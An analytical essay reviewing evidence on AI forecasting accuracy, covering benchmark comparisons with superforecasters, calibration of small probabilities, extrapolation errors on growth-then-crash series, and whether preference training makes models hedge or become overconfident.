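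In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed to the superforecasters' lead on market questions, where they scored 80.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi's system was at 76.6. Most of the superforecasters' fall came from the way the index accounts for question difficulty rather than from their forecasts. Before calculating the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, and Dominus found that this average had risen by 37 percent since the spring. The adjusted Brier scores behind the August figures were −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi's system, a difference of less than 0.005.

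Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment, because the likelihood ratio between forecasts of 100 and 92 percent is only 1.09 to 1. If rates had stayed the same, a forecast of 100 percent would have received an infinite penalty under the log score.

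Some skilled human forecasters now think better of AI forecasting than they did. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close. He has a commercial interest, since he works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

### Metaculus FutureEval

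FutureEval avoids relying on an old human baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus selects the ten best bots on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for ten professional forecasters. If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot probability / professional probability). If it doesn't, the formula uses the probability each team gave to the event not happening. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

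The scores below come from Wilson and, for the intervals, *FutureEval Spring Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

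Metaculus' professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in early 2025 but not in spring 2026, although Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that they had done so in every competition. The best individual forecasters are still people. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

FutureEval's scoring is based on logarithms, so it is more sensitive to small probabilities than the Brier score, but a season is still far too short to test whether those probabilities are accurate. If the bots gave 1 percent to events with a true chance of 0.1 percent, they would lose an average of 0.67 points per question. If a fifth of the questions were like this, the error would lower the bots' average score by about 0.13 points, which is too small to detect when the spring interval is more than seven points wide.

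A single surprise could have the opposite effect. In spring 2026, the professionals led the bots by a total of about 124 points over 99 questions. They would gain that much from a single event if they gave it a 3.5 percent chance, the bots gave it 1 percent, and it happened. But most seasons may contain no such event. Only 63 of the 99 questions were yes-or-no, and if 13 of those asked about events that each had a 2 percent chance, there would be a 77 percent chance that none of them happened. The team with the lower forecasts would then gain slightly on each of those 13 questions, whether or not its forecasts were better.

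Metaculus also doesn't penalize bots for some of their worst errors, because its system rejects any numerical forecast that puts little or no probability inside the question's permitted range.

### How many questions concern rare events

Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent. That gives roughly 1,600 questions, out of about 3,200 resolved, in which either "yes" or "no" had a market probability below 5 percent. If these questions were independent, they would be enough to test forecasts of 1 percent, but not 0.1 percent.

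The human side of the comparison is much smaller, with only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters. A lower share of these were near-certain, at most 28 questions. If each of those had a 2 percent chance of a surprise, there was a better than even chance of seeing no surprises at all. The claim of parity is therefore based on almost no evidence about how people and models compare on rare events.

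The ForecastBench scores indirectly suggest which way the models err. Dominus grouped 423,396 forecasts, most of them from AI systems, by how far the market price was from 50 percent. The average entry's Brier score, relative to the market's, was 0.035 worse on near-certain questions than on evenly balanced ones. If the average entry did not beat the market on the balanced questions, it trailed the market by at least 0.035 on the near-certain ones. If those prices were about right, a gap of 0.035 means the forecasts were typically around 19 points from the price, since 0.19² is about 0.035. A forecast can't be 19 points below a price of 3 percent, so errors this large on low-priced questions must be overestimates.

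This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. A few huge misses could produce the same average as many moderate ones. Many entries came from weak or old models, and any market prices they were given dated from ten days before the forecast was due, so some prices were probably out of date. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or could not be distinguished from it, the difference between the two kinds of question was only 0.013. The best systems may therefore overstate small probabilities much less, or not at all.

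The institute could show how accurate each system's low forecasts are by counting how often events happened among its forecasts of 0 to 1 percent, 1 to 2 percent and so on. An average Brier score barely reflects errors in this range. If a system said 3 percent for every event whose true probability was 0.1 percent, and such events made up half the market questions, its average score would worsen by only 0.0004, less than a tenth of the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

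Prophet Arena probably has an even larger share of low probabilities. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) collected 1,367 events from prediction markets, divided into 72,136 yes-or-no contracts, or about 53 per event. The event "Who will win the 2025–26 NBA Championship?", for example, has one contract for each team. If exactly one contract per event had paid out, the base rate would have been 1.9 percent. The real rate is probably higher, because some events, such as which people a president will meet, can have several contracts that pay out.

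Yang and colleagues report that many models had small calibration errors, but a forecaster who gave every team the same chance would also have a small error. Contracts on the same event depend on one another, so the effective sample size is closer to 1,367 than to 72,136. The models also saw current market prices before they answered, so they could have been well calibrated by relying on those prices.

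### Events that models called unlikely

KalshiBench provides direct counts of outcomes. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025, along with the rules for each question. The models had to answer yes or no, then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer was yes. The middle columns of the table cover forecasts below 10 percent. The last column shows how often a model was wrong when it was more than 90 percent sure of its answer, whether yes or no.

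| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Events that happened | Wrong when over 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) | 21% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 (26%) | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 (36%) | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 (20%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 28% |

In this test, the models' low forecasts were much too low. Claude gave 36 events a probability of about 5 percent, and seven of them happened, nearly four times as many as forecast. If its forecasts had been right and the questions independent, seven or more would have happened in fewer than one in 200 such tests. But with only 36 forecasts, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 percent.

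The other four models seem to have given their confidence in their yes-or-no answers, although the instructions asked for the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 for 299 of the 300 questions, but only about 40 percent of the events happened. If those numbers had been probabilities of yes, nearly all its answers would have been yes, and about 41 percent would have been correct. In fact, 65 percent were correct, so it must often have answered no and given its confidence in that answer. A 95 next to a "no" means a 5 percent chance of yes, but Nel's calibration figures count it as a 95 percent chance.

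This undermines one of Nel's main findings, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The misreading is largely responsible for GPT-5.2's calibration error of 0.395, the worst of the five models, and probably also for the finding that four of the five did worse than someone who always gave the base rate.

The last column of the table shows overconfidence under either reading of the numbers. A calibrated model should be wrong less than 10 percent of the time when its confidence is above 90 percent, but these models were wrong 15 to 32 percent of the time. The low forecasts from Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek are probably also estimates that an event was unlikely, because a model would hardly choose an answer and then give it 4 percent confidence. But these forecasts leave out the unlikely events that the models recorded as a confident "no".

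### Why the two results differ

ForecastBench suggests that the average entry overstates small probabilities, while KalshiBench suggests that models understate them. One possible reason for the understatement is that the models lacked recent information. Claude's training data ended in April 2025 and Nel's prompt included no news, so its forecasts could not reflect anything that had made an event more likely over the summer. A forecast of 5 percent might have been reasonable in April but far too low by October.

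The mix of questions matters too. About 40 percent of the events in KalshiBench happened, so even the questions that a model considered unlikely contained many that came true. Claude gave a forecast below 10 percent to about 6 percent of the events that happened and 16 percent of those that did not. In a set where 40 percent of events happen, this produces the 19 percent in the table. Suppose Claude did the same in a set where only 4 percent of events happen:

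(0.04 × 0.058) / (0.04 × 0.058 + 0.96 × 0.162) ≈ 1.5%

Its average forecast of 5.4 percent would then be nearly four times too high instead of nearly four times too low. This assumes that Claude would be equally likely to give low forecasts in both sets. It would probably give them more often in the second, because rarer events tend to look less likely. But the example shows that the same model can understate small probabilities on one set of questions and overstate them on another.

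KalshiBench is therefore a poor guide to how well models forecast disasters, most of which have a very low base rate. It also groups all forecasts below 10 percent together. A better test would use a set of questions with a base rate of 1 or 2 percent, group forecasts into narrower ranges, and give the models current news.

### Copying the market price

A model can score well on market questions by copying the market price. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters receive the market price from the day the questions were prepared. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

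In these tests, models forecast market questions better when they saw the market price. Karger and colleagues report that, with one set of instructions, seeing the price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 in both runs. In a larger comparison, Dominus found that the institute's own test models had a median Brier Index of 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 percent. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the models that saw it usually did worse than the price alone.

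Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the benchmark, and found that superforecasters added far more information than the models. The strongest exceptions in Dominus's analysis were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. Both beat the market in tests without the correction (p = 0.004 and 0.017), which are reasonable to report because other people had singled out both before the analysis. Copying market prices therefore does not fully explain why Cassi's system matches the superforecasters.

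Copying is hard to detect when probabilities are small. Dominus counts a forecast as copied if it is within half a percentage point of the price, and by this measure one of the top 30 entries copied 67 percent of the time. But if a contract is priced at 1 percent, any forecast from 0.5 to 1.5 percent counts as a copy, even one made without seeing the price. Correlation, by contrast, can miss real differences between forecasts and prices. A model that changed every price below 5 percent to 2 percent would lose all the distinctions among those events, yet its correlation with the market would hardly fall.

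Low-priced contracts tend to be overpriced, so a model that copies market prices will tend to give small probabilities that are too high. The larger problem is that many of the disasters a government worries about have no active market, and success at adjusting market prices does not show that a system can estimate a risk without them. The scores without prices come closer to testing this, but they are for bare models that could not search for news, so they probably understate what a full forecasting system can do.

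### Leaked outcomes

Researchers can test models without waiting for events to happen by asking them to forecast past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. Paleka and colleagues explain that such tests are hard to trust. A model may have learned the outcome during training, since developers' stated cutoff dates can be wrong and later training may add newer information. A model that can search the web may also find a page updated after the event.

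Leaked outcomes can make estimates of rare events look much better than they are. Suppose a model gives 1 percent to each of 1,000 events whose true probability is 2 percent, and 20 of them happen. A test without leaks would show that the model's forecasts were half what they should have been. But if the model had already learned about ten of the 20 events and gave those ten 95 percent, its other 990 forecasts would still be 1 percent. Ten of those 990 events happened, which is almost exactly 1 percent, so the model's low forecasts would look perfectly calibrated.

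Disasters are especially likely to leak in this way, because a model can learn about a war from thousands of articles, but few articles report that a war didn't start. The leak therefore raises forecasts mostly for events that happened, which takes those events out of the group of low forecasts and makes forecasts that are too low look accurate.

In KalshiBench, Nel kept only questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest of the models' stated cutoff dates. If some outcomes leaked into the training data anyway, the table probably understates the error in the models' low forecasts. ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena avoid this problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known.

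## Forecasts of quantities that grow fast and then reverse

Case counts early in an epidemic, prices during hyperinflation and house prices in a bubble can multiply for months before they level off or collapse. A forecaster who has seen only the growth has to judge how long it will last. In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported that more capable language models tended to make worse long-range forecasts of such series than less capable ones.

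The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th), which they joined into a distribution and scored with CRPS. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between ability and forecast accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

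### Forecasting a strategy game

The first series came from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade, do research and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer players start a game among themselves, and the researchers freeze it at turn 60. The language model reads a report of about 300 lines on the game so far, then forecasts quantities such as each civilisation's treasury at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers get the outcomes by letting the game run on, so no model can have learned them in training. The models answered questions about the report itself almost perfectly, so misreading does not explain their forecasting errors.

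At turn 90 the rank correlation between capability and performance was +0.67, so more capable models clearly did better. By turn 270 it had fallen to −0.42. In a random pair of these models, the more capable one would have the better score roughly 74 percent of the time at turn 90 and roughly 36 percent at turn 270.

The reversal appeared only in quantities that can fall. At turn 270, the correlation was −0.46 for treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which never falls, and for the overall game score. Only the treasury correlation was statistically significant on its own. In 91 percent of cases, the treasury had lost more than 40 percent of its peak value by the end.

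The 95 percent interval for the overall figure of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. It reflects uncertainty about the choice of models but not about the choice of games, of which there were only 11. Civilisations in the same game also share wars, so their outcomes are not independent.

### Epidemics, prices and a linear control

To find out what caused the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In each, infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission at some point between day 70 and day 149. The researchers gave the models the first 60 days as a list of unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, the researchers also made series that grew linearly and then crashed in the same way.

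They also used real records, again without labels. The largest set covers measles in the United States before the vaccine. It contains 1,339 "state-seasons", each recording one state's cases in one season between 1928 and 1962. The models received 12 weeks of data from each season, starting from the late-summer low.

| Series | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
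| Linear growth with crashes | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 American cities from 2006 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
| Influenza, 50 recent series | +0.14 | includes zero (p = 0.50) |

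Crashes alone did not cause the reversal, since more capable models did better on the linear series, even when the drop was permanent (+0.70). The reversal also does not affect all disease data. It was absent for influenza, and Merrill and colleagues attribute this to flu's slower growth, since the typical overshoot was only threefold even in the most explosive historical flu epidemics. A second influenza test, on those epidemics, also found no reversal, but it included only seven models.

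The measles data cover many state-seasons, but the result is less secure than that suggests because the correlation compares only about 28 models. Without the three Mistral models, the correlation shrinks to −0.20 and is no longer significant. The game result held up better, with the correlation strengthening to −0.68 when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 model families.

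### How a higher 90th percentile loses

The scores for each percentile show that the error came from the upper end of the forecasts. In the game, for the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between ability and accuracy at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. At the 10th percentile it hardly changed. More capable models had raised their 90th percentile forecasts to follow the growth curve but left their 10th percentile forecasts where they were.

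An invented example shows the effect. An outbreak has reached 100 cases a week and has been doubling every week. If the doubling continued, it would reach 25,600 cases a week in eight weeks. Two models forecast the weekly count eight weeks ahead. Both put the 10th percentile at 50 and the median at 400, but the cautious model puts the 90th percentile at 1,000 and the extrapolating model puts it at 25,600. The table gives the pinball loss for the 90th percentile.

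| Cases in week eight | Cautious model | Extrapolating model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 2,540 |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 2,260 |
| 25,600 | 22,140 | 0 |

If the outbreak fades to 200 cases, each model's 10th percentile adds only 15 to its penalty, but the extrapolating model's 90th percentile adds 2,540. Two weeks ahead, the growth curve reaches only 400 cases, so a model that followed it would receive a penalty of just 20 if cases fell to 200. Following the curve can therefore improve a model's score at short horizons and badly worsen it at longer ones.

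Extrapolating is not always a mistake, however. Suppose the outbreak will either fade to 200 cases or reach 25,600. The extrapolating model has the lower expected loss at the 90th percentile whenever the chance of continued growth is above 10 percent. A test that includes only outbreaks that faded cannot show whether the model was right to allow for continued growth.

### Why yes-or-no scores show improvement

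More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. For quantities that can fall, Merrill and colleagues also converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities of exceeding a threshold. The correlation was +0.50 when they scored these probabilities with the Brier score, but −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts with CRPS, so the format of the questions does not explain the difference.

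The outbreak example can produce the same contradiction. Suppose two such outbreaks end at 200 and 3,000 cases, and each model estimates the probability that each outbreak will exceed 1,000. The cautious model's 90th percentile is 1,000, so it gives 10 percent both times, for an average Brier score of 0.41. If the extrapolating model gives 40 percent both times, its average is 0.26, which is better. Yet its average pinball loss at the 90th percentile is 2,400, compared with 940 for the cautious model. The scores disagree because pinball loss keeps growing as the 90th percentile moves further above the outcome, while the Brier score on one question can never exceed 1.

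This can also happen at higher thresholds. For measles 16 weeks ahead, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of observed case counts. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. Since CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, their extra error must come mainly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, where they gave too much probability to case counts that seldom or never occurred.

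This limits what the study shows about rare disasters. The more capable model is still the better choice for estimating whether an outbreak will pass a level that one season in ten reaches. But it could badly mislead someone who needs the whole distribution, for example to calculate expected losses or decide how many doses to stockpile. A planner who buys enough doses for the 90th percentile would prepare for 25,600 cases using the extrapolating model's forecast and 1,000 using the cautious model's.

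### Telling the model what the numbers are

Knowing that a series describes an epidemic is good reason to expect a peak. Telling the model what the series was helped in some cases but not in others. Giving the country and starting date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation rose by 0.86 for house prices, going from negative to positive, and by 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, but did not change for hyperinflation. In the measles data, adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

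The improvement on COVID-19 may come from memorized outcomes, since the pandemic was over before most of these models finished training, and more capable models have probably memorized more about it. The measles sentence is a cleaner test because it omitted the disease, place and year.

When the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each country at the time, 46 of 48 answers correctly identified the crisis, so ignorance does not explain the failure on hyperinflation. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that prices "could also stabilize (currency reform)" but still extended the trend, giving figures about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue made little difference for hyperinflation or COVID-19, though it weakened the effect for house prices.

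Models may hold information that their written forecasts leave out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to read a forecast from a model's internal activity. The probes' forecasts were substantially better calibrated than the models' written ones. The experiment did not involve series that grow and crash, so it offers only a possible explanation for the Brazilian case.

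### Size and post-training in Llama

The 29 models differ in many ways besides general ability, so Merrill and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with Llama-3.1, a family of open models from Meta. They tested base and post-trained versions of two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received only the numbers from 100 simulated epidemics and continued each sequence ten times.

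Increasing model size made the forecasts worse even without post-training. The larger base model's average error 210 days ahead was about 22 times the smaller one's, after the researchers excluded the most extreme series. Post-training increased the error further, and the table gives the share of epidemics in which it did so at least tenfold.

| Days ahead | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
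|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 27% | 51% |
| 210 | 41% | 63% |

Post-training raised the median error on epidemics at 210 days by 19 percent in the smaller model and 34-fold in the larger one. On linear series, it never raised the error at 210 days tenfold in either model.

The models were continuing a sequence of numbers with no hint of what it measured, so their errors don't reflect judgment about epidemics in the ordinary sense. The larger post-trained model's average error exceeded 10 million billion infections a day, in simulated populations of at most a million people. A simple check against population size would have caught the worst results. The post-trained versions also had to work without the chat format they were trained to use, which may have hurt them, although they handled the linear series well. Meta has not released versions from between the stages of post-training,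 so the comparison can't show which part was responsible. The effect was the opposite of the hedging toward the middle that researchers often link to preference training.

### How far the finding reaches

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had already reversed in them. They acknowledge that the results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often models would fail in practice. Selecting series that crashed is also another form of the forecaster's dilemma, because it favours any forecaster who doubts growth. The measles data are better because they include both mild and severe seasons, but every season peaks and declines, so they cannot be used to test how models would do if growth had a real chance of continuing. The researchers did not test series that grew fast and never reversed.

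More reasoning seems unlikely to remove the problem. The researchers set reasoning to the lowest level available in every test except the game, where models used their default settings. In the game, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned before answering, somewhat stronger than in the whole group. The researchers also repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning for three leading models, and the models' long-range errors hardly changed, though three models are a small sample. None of the models could run code or search for news, so the results provide little evidence about full forecasting systems, which might fit an epidemic model before answering.

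Newer models have since overtaken all 29. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of their successors. It used the same game and the same five percentiles with 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All 11 reasoned before answering and forecast between 60 and 300 turns ahead. More capable models did better, with rank correlations between capability and performance of +0.84, +0.67 and +0.92 in three versions of the test.

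This does not refute the earlier result, because the scoring was different. Li and colleagues limited how much any one set of bad forecasts could count, and they scored treasury and population on a logarithmic scale, where an overshoot from 200 to 25,600 no longer outweighs all the other errors. In the example with outbreaks ending at 200 and 3,000 cases, taking natural logarithms first gives the extrapolating model an average pinball loss of 0.35 and the cautious one 0.57, which reverses their ranking. Li and colleagues also changed how the game's computer players behave, so it is unclear whether newer models have stopped overshooting or the new score penalises it less. Original units make more sense when each extra case does about the same harm, and logarithms when the aim is to judge growth rates.

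Exaggeration only partly describes the errors of capable models, because upper limits across the models were also too low far more often than they should have been. On average, only 61 percent of outcomes fell below the forecast 90th percentile for quantities that can fall in the game at turn 270, and only 21 percent did for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90 percent, but they scored worse under CRPS because their overshoots, when they happened, were enormous.

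The models also underestimated collapses. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasuries were below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts at turns 240 and 270. More capable models were no better at anticipating these falls. It is not known whether people would do better. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 questions, the group's average forecast was no more accurate than spreading probability evenly over the available ranges.

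### How often outcomes fall outside the range

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a broader test of numerical forecasts, and its results depend less on which crashing series are chosen. It has 1,000 questions taken from news articles, with answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was about the size of the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. Eleven models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a range meant to contain the true figure 90 percent of the time.

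None of the models came close to the 90 percent target. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last at 61.5. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain only two or three points of these gaps. When three models were tested at confidence levels of 80, 90 and 95 percent, they fell further short as the target rose.

The true gap may be larger, because a model could answer some of the questions from older news. Of the paper's three sample questions, one asked for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025 and another for a climate finance pledge that governments had agreed in 2024. Such questions would make a model's ranges seem more reliable than they are for events that are still uncertain.

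Models' ranges missed the answer most often when it was very large. Most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80 percent of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of the time when it was above 100,000, with several below 50 percent. The questions were not specifically about disasters, but the result matters for them because their costs and death tolls are often large numbers.

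Better models and clearer instructions helped somewhat. Newer versions generally beat older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the answer 65 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 73 percent at the highest, though GPT-5.1 did best at the middle setting. Stating the 90 percent target also helped. Without it, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer only 68 percent of the time. Merrill and colleagues likewise found that more capable models set more realistic upper limits. Qin and Andriushchenko also score on a logarithmic scale, so their results provide little information about the consequences of very large overshoots.

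The ends of a 90 percent range can be read as forecasts of unlikely events. If the range leaves out equal chances on each side, the outcome should land above it 5 percent of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko do not report how many answers fell above the ranges and how many below. If the misses were evenly split, outcomes landed above Gemini's ranges about 10 percent of the time and above DeepSeek's about 19 percent, so events to which the models' ranges implied a 1-in-20 chance happened two to four times as often as forecast.

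## Preference training and hedging toward the middle

Before releasing a language model, developers usually have people compare pairs of its answers, then train it to produce more of the kind they preferred. Some researchers blame this preference training for forecasts that stay too close to 50 percent. If they are right, it should also raise estimates of the probability of rare events, which are well below 50 percent. There is good evidence that preference training damages calibration, but most of it shows models becoming too confident, and hardly any of it concerns probabilities below 5 percent.

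### How caution could enter a forecast

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will prefer and gives each one a score. The developer then trains the language model to maximise a quantity that *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out:

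average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ fine-tuned model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the fine-tuned model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

According to the hedging explanation, language models learn to hedge from people's comparisons of their answers. A person comparing two forecasts of a remote event, "0.1 percent" and "2 percent, because surprises are possible", cannot check which is better, but the second sounds more careful. If people tend to choose it, the reward model learns to give such forecasts higher scores. The language model then learns to leave room for surprises in every forecast, even when a surprise is extremely unlikely.

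A modest preference could have a large effect. The best trade-off in the formula multiplies each answer's probability under the fine-tuned model by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes "0.1 percent" 60 percent of the time and "2 percent" 10 percent of the time. If "2 percent" earns one more point of reward and β is 0.2, training multiplies its odds relative to "0.1 percent" by e⁵, or about 148. The model will then write "2 percent" about 25 times as often as "0.1 percent", regardless of how often the event happens.

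### The same models before and after training

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions and compared the probability it assigned to each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The model was highly calibrated before post-training and significantly worse afterwards, but the comparison doesn't separate preference training from the rest of post-training. The report also mentions that RLHF can leave a model "excessively hedging", but this refers to replies to harmless requests, not forecasts.

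Later studies found the same decline in other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1 percent. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.74 percent to the error. A possible reason, reported in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user.

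Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, came closer to identifying the training stage responsible. They asked models each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had no post-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through DPO was not.

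Their explanation relies on proper scoring rules. Initial training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise one such rule, the log score for the next word. A model that is 70 percent confident in answers that are right 60 percent of the time could lower its penalty by becoming less confident, so training tends to remove such errors. Preference training does not use a proper scoring rule, so it lacks this correction. The result is good evidence that DPO harms calibration, at least in one family of models. It shows little about rare events, because the smallest share above zero that 50 samples can give is 2 percent and the calibration test used only the most common answer.

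These studies used word probabilities or repeated answers, whereas most forecasting systems rely on written numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. The scores were spread widely before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues traced this change to the reward. They attached a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another, then had reward models compare the two. The reward models consistently favoured the confident copy, even when people had rejected the answer. They then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only in good answers. Language models trained with it were better calibrated than models trained on the same kind of prompts with the original reward model. This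 is close to a controlled experiment, and it supports the idea that the reward shapes written confidence. But the original reward favoured confidence, and the hedging explanation requires a reward that favours caution.

It is unclear how such a reward would change a forecast of 1 percent, because a confidence score of 9 out of 10 is both a bold claim and a large number. If the reward is for boldness, training would push the forecast toward zero, but if it is for large numbers, training would push the forecast up. Leng and colleagues did not test forecasts of events. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites other evidence that models learn to sound decisive, from research in which they used few hedging words.

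The best evidence for hedging comes from *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), which tested predictions of uncertain outcomes. When the researchers measured confidence from the word probabilities of multiple-choice answers, tuned models were overconfident and base models were not. When they asked for a number instead, base models were overconfident and tuned models were about neutral, neither overconfident nor underconfident. Tuned models therefore wrote more moderate probabilities, as the hedging explanation predicts, but this corrected the overconfidence seen in base models. The result also fits a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues, described in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), that the written confidence of RLHF-trained models is often better calibrated than their word probabilities.

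Post-training can also make forecasts wilder, as it did when Merrill and colleagues had Llama-3.1 models extend simulated epidemics.

### Bridgewater's examples of hedging

The investment firm Bridgewater's report on its AIA Forecaster is a common source for the claim that preference training causes hedging. Alur and colleagues write in the report that models tend to forecast about 60 percent when the true probability is 85 percent, and that this bias likely stems from RLHF. They illustrate the bias with two excerpts from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, but do not test whether RLHF causes it.

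In one excerpt, o3 estimated the chance that an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. It started at 62 percent, considered the risk of surprises such as bad news from the Federal Reserve, and settled on 60 percent. The historical rate was about 61 percent, so this is weak evidence of a harmful bias.

The other excerpt is more relevant to rare events. The question was whether the Brazilian swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated from the record's 14-year history that he had a 0.13 percent chance of losing it in any week, or about 0.6 percent in a month. Yet it started with a 98 percent chance that he would keep the record and lowered this to a final 97 "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". That left a 3 percent chance that he would lose it, about five times the rate it had calculated.

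That may still have been a good forecast. The Paris Olympics fell in that month, and swimmers break records more often at major competitions, a point included in o3's explanation. The forecast also allowed for an error on Wikipedia, the question's source. This can improve a benchmark score, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of the event's probability. The record wasn't broken, but one outcome can't show whether 3 percent was too high.

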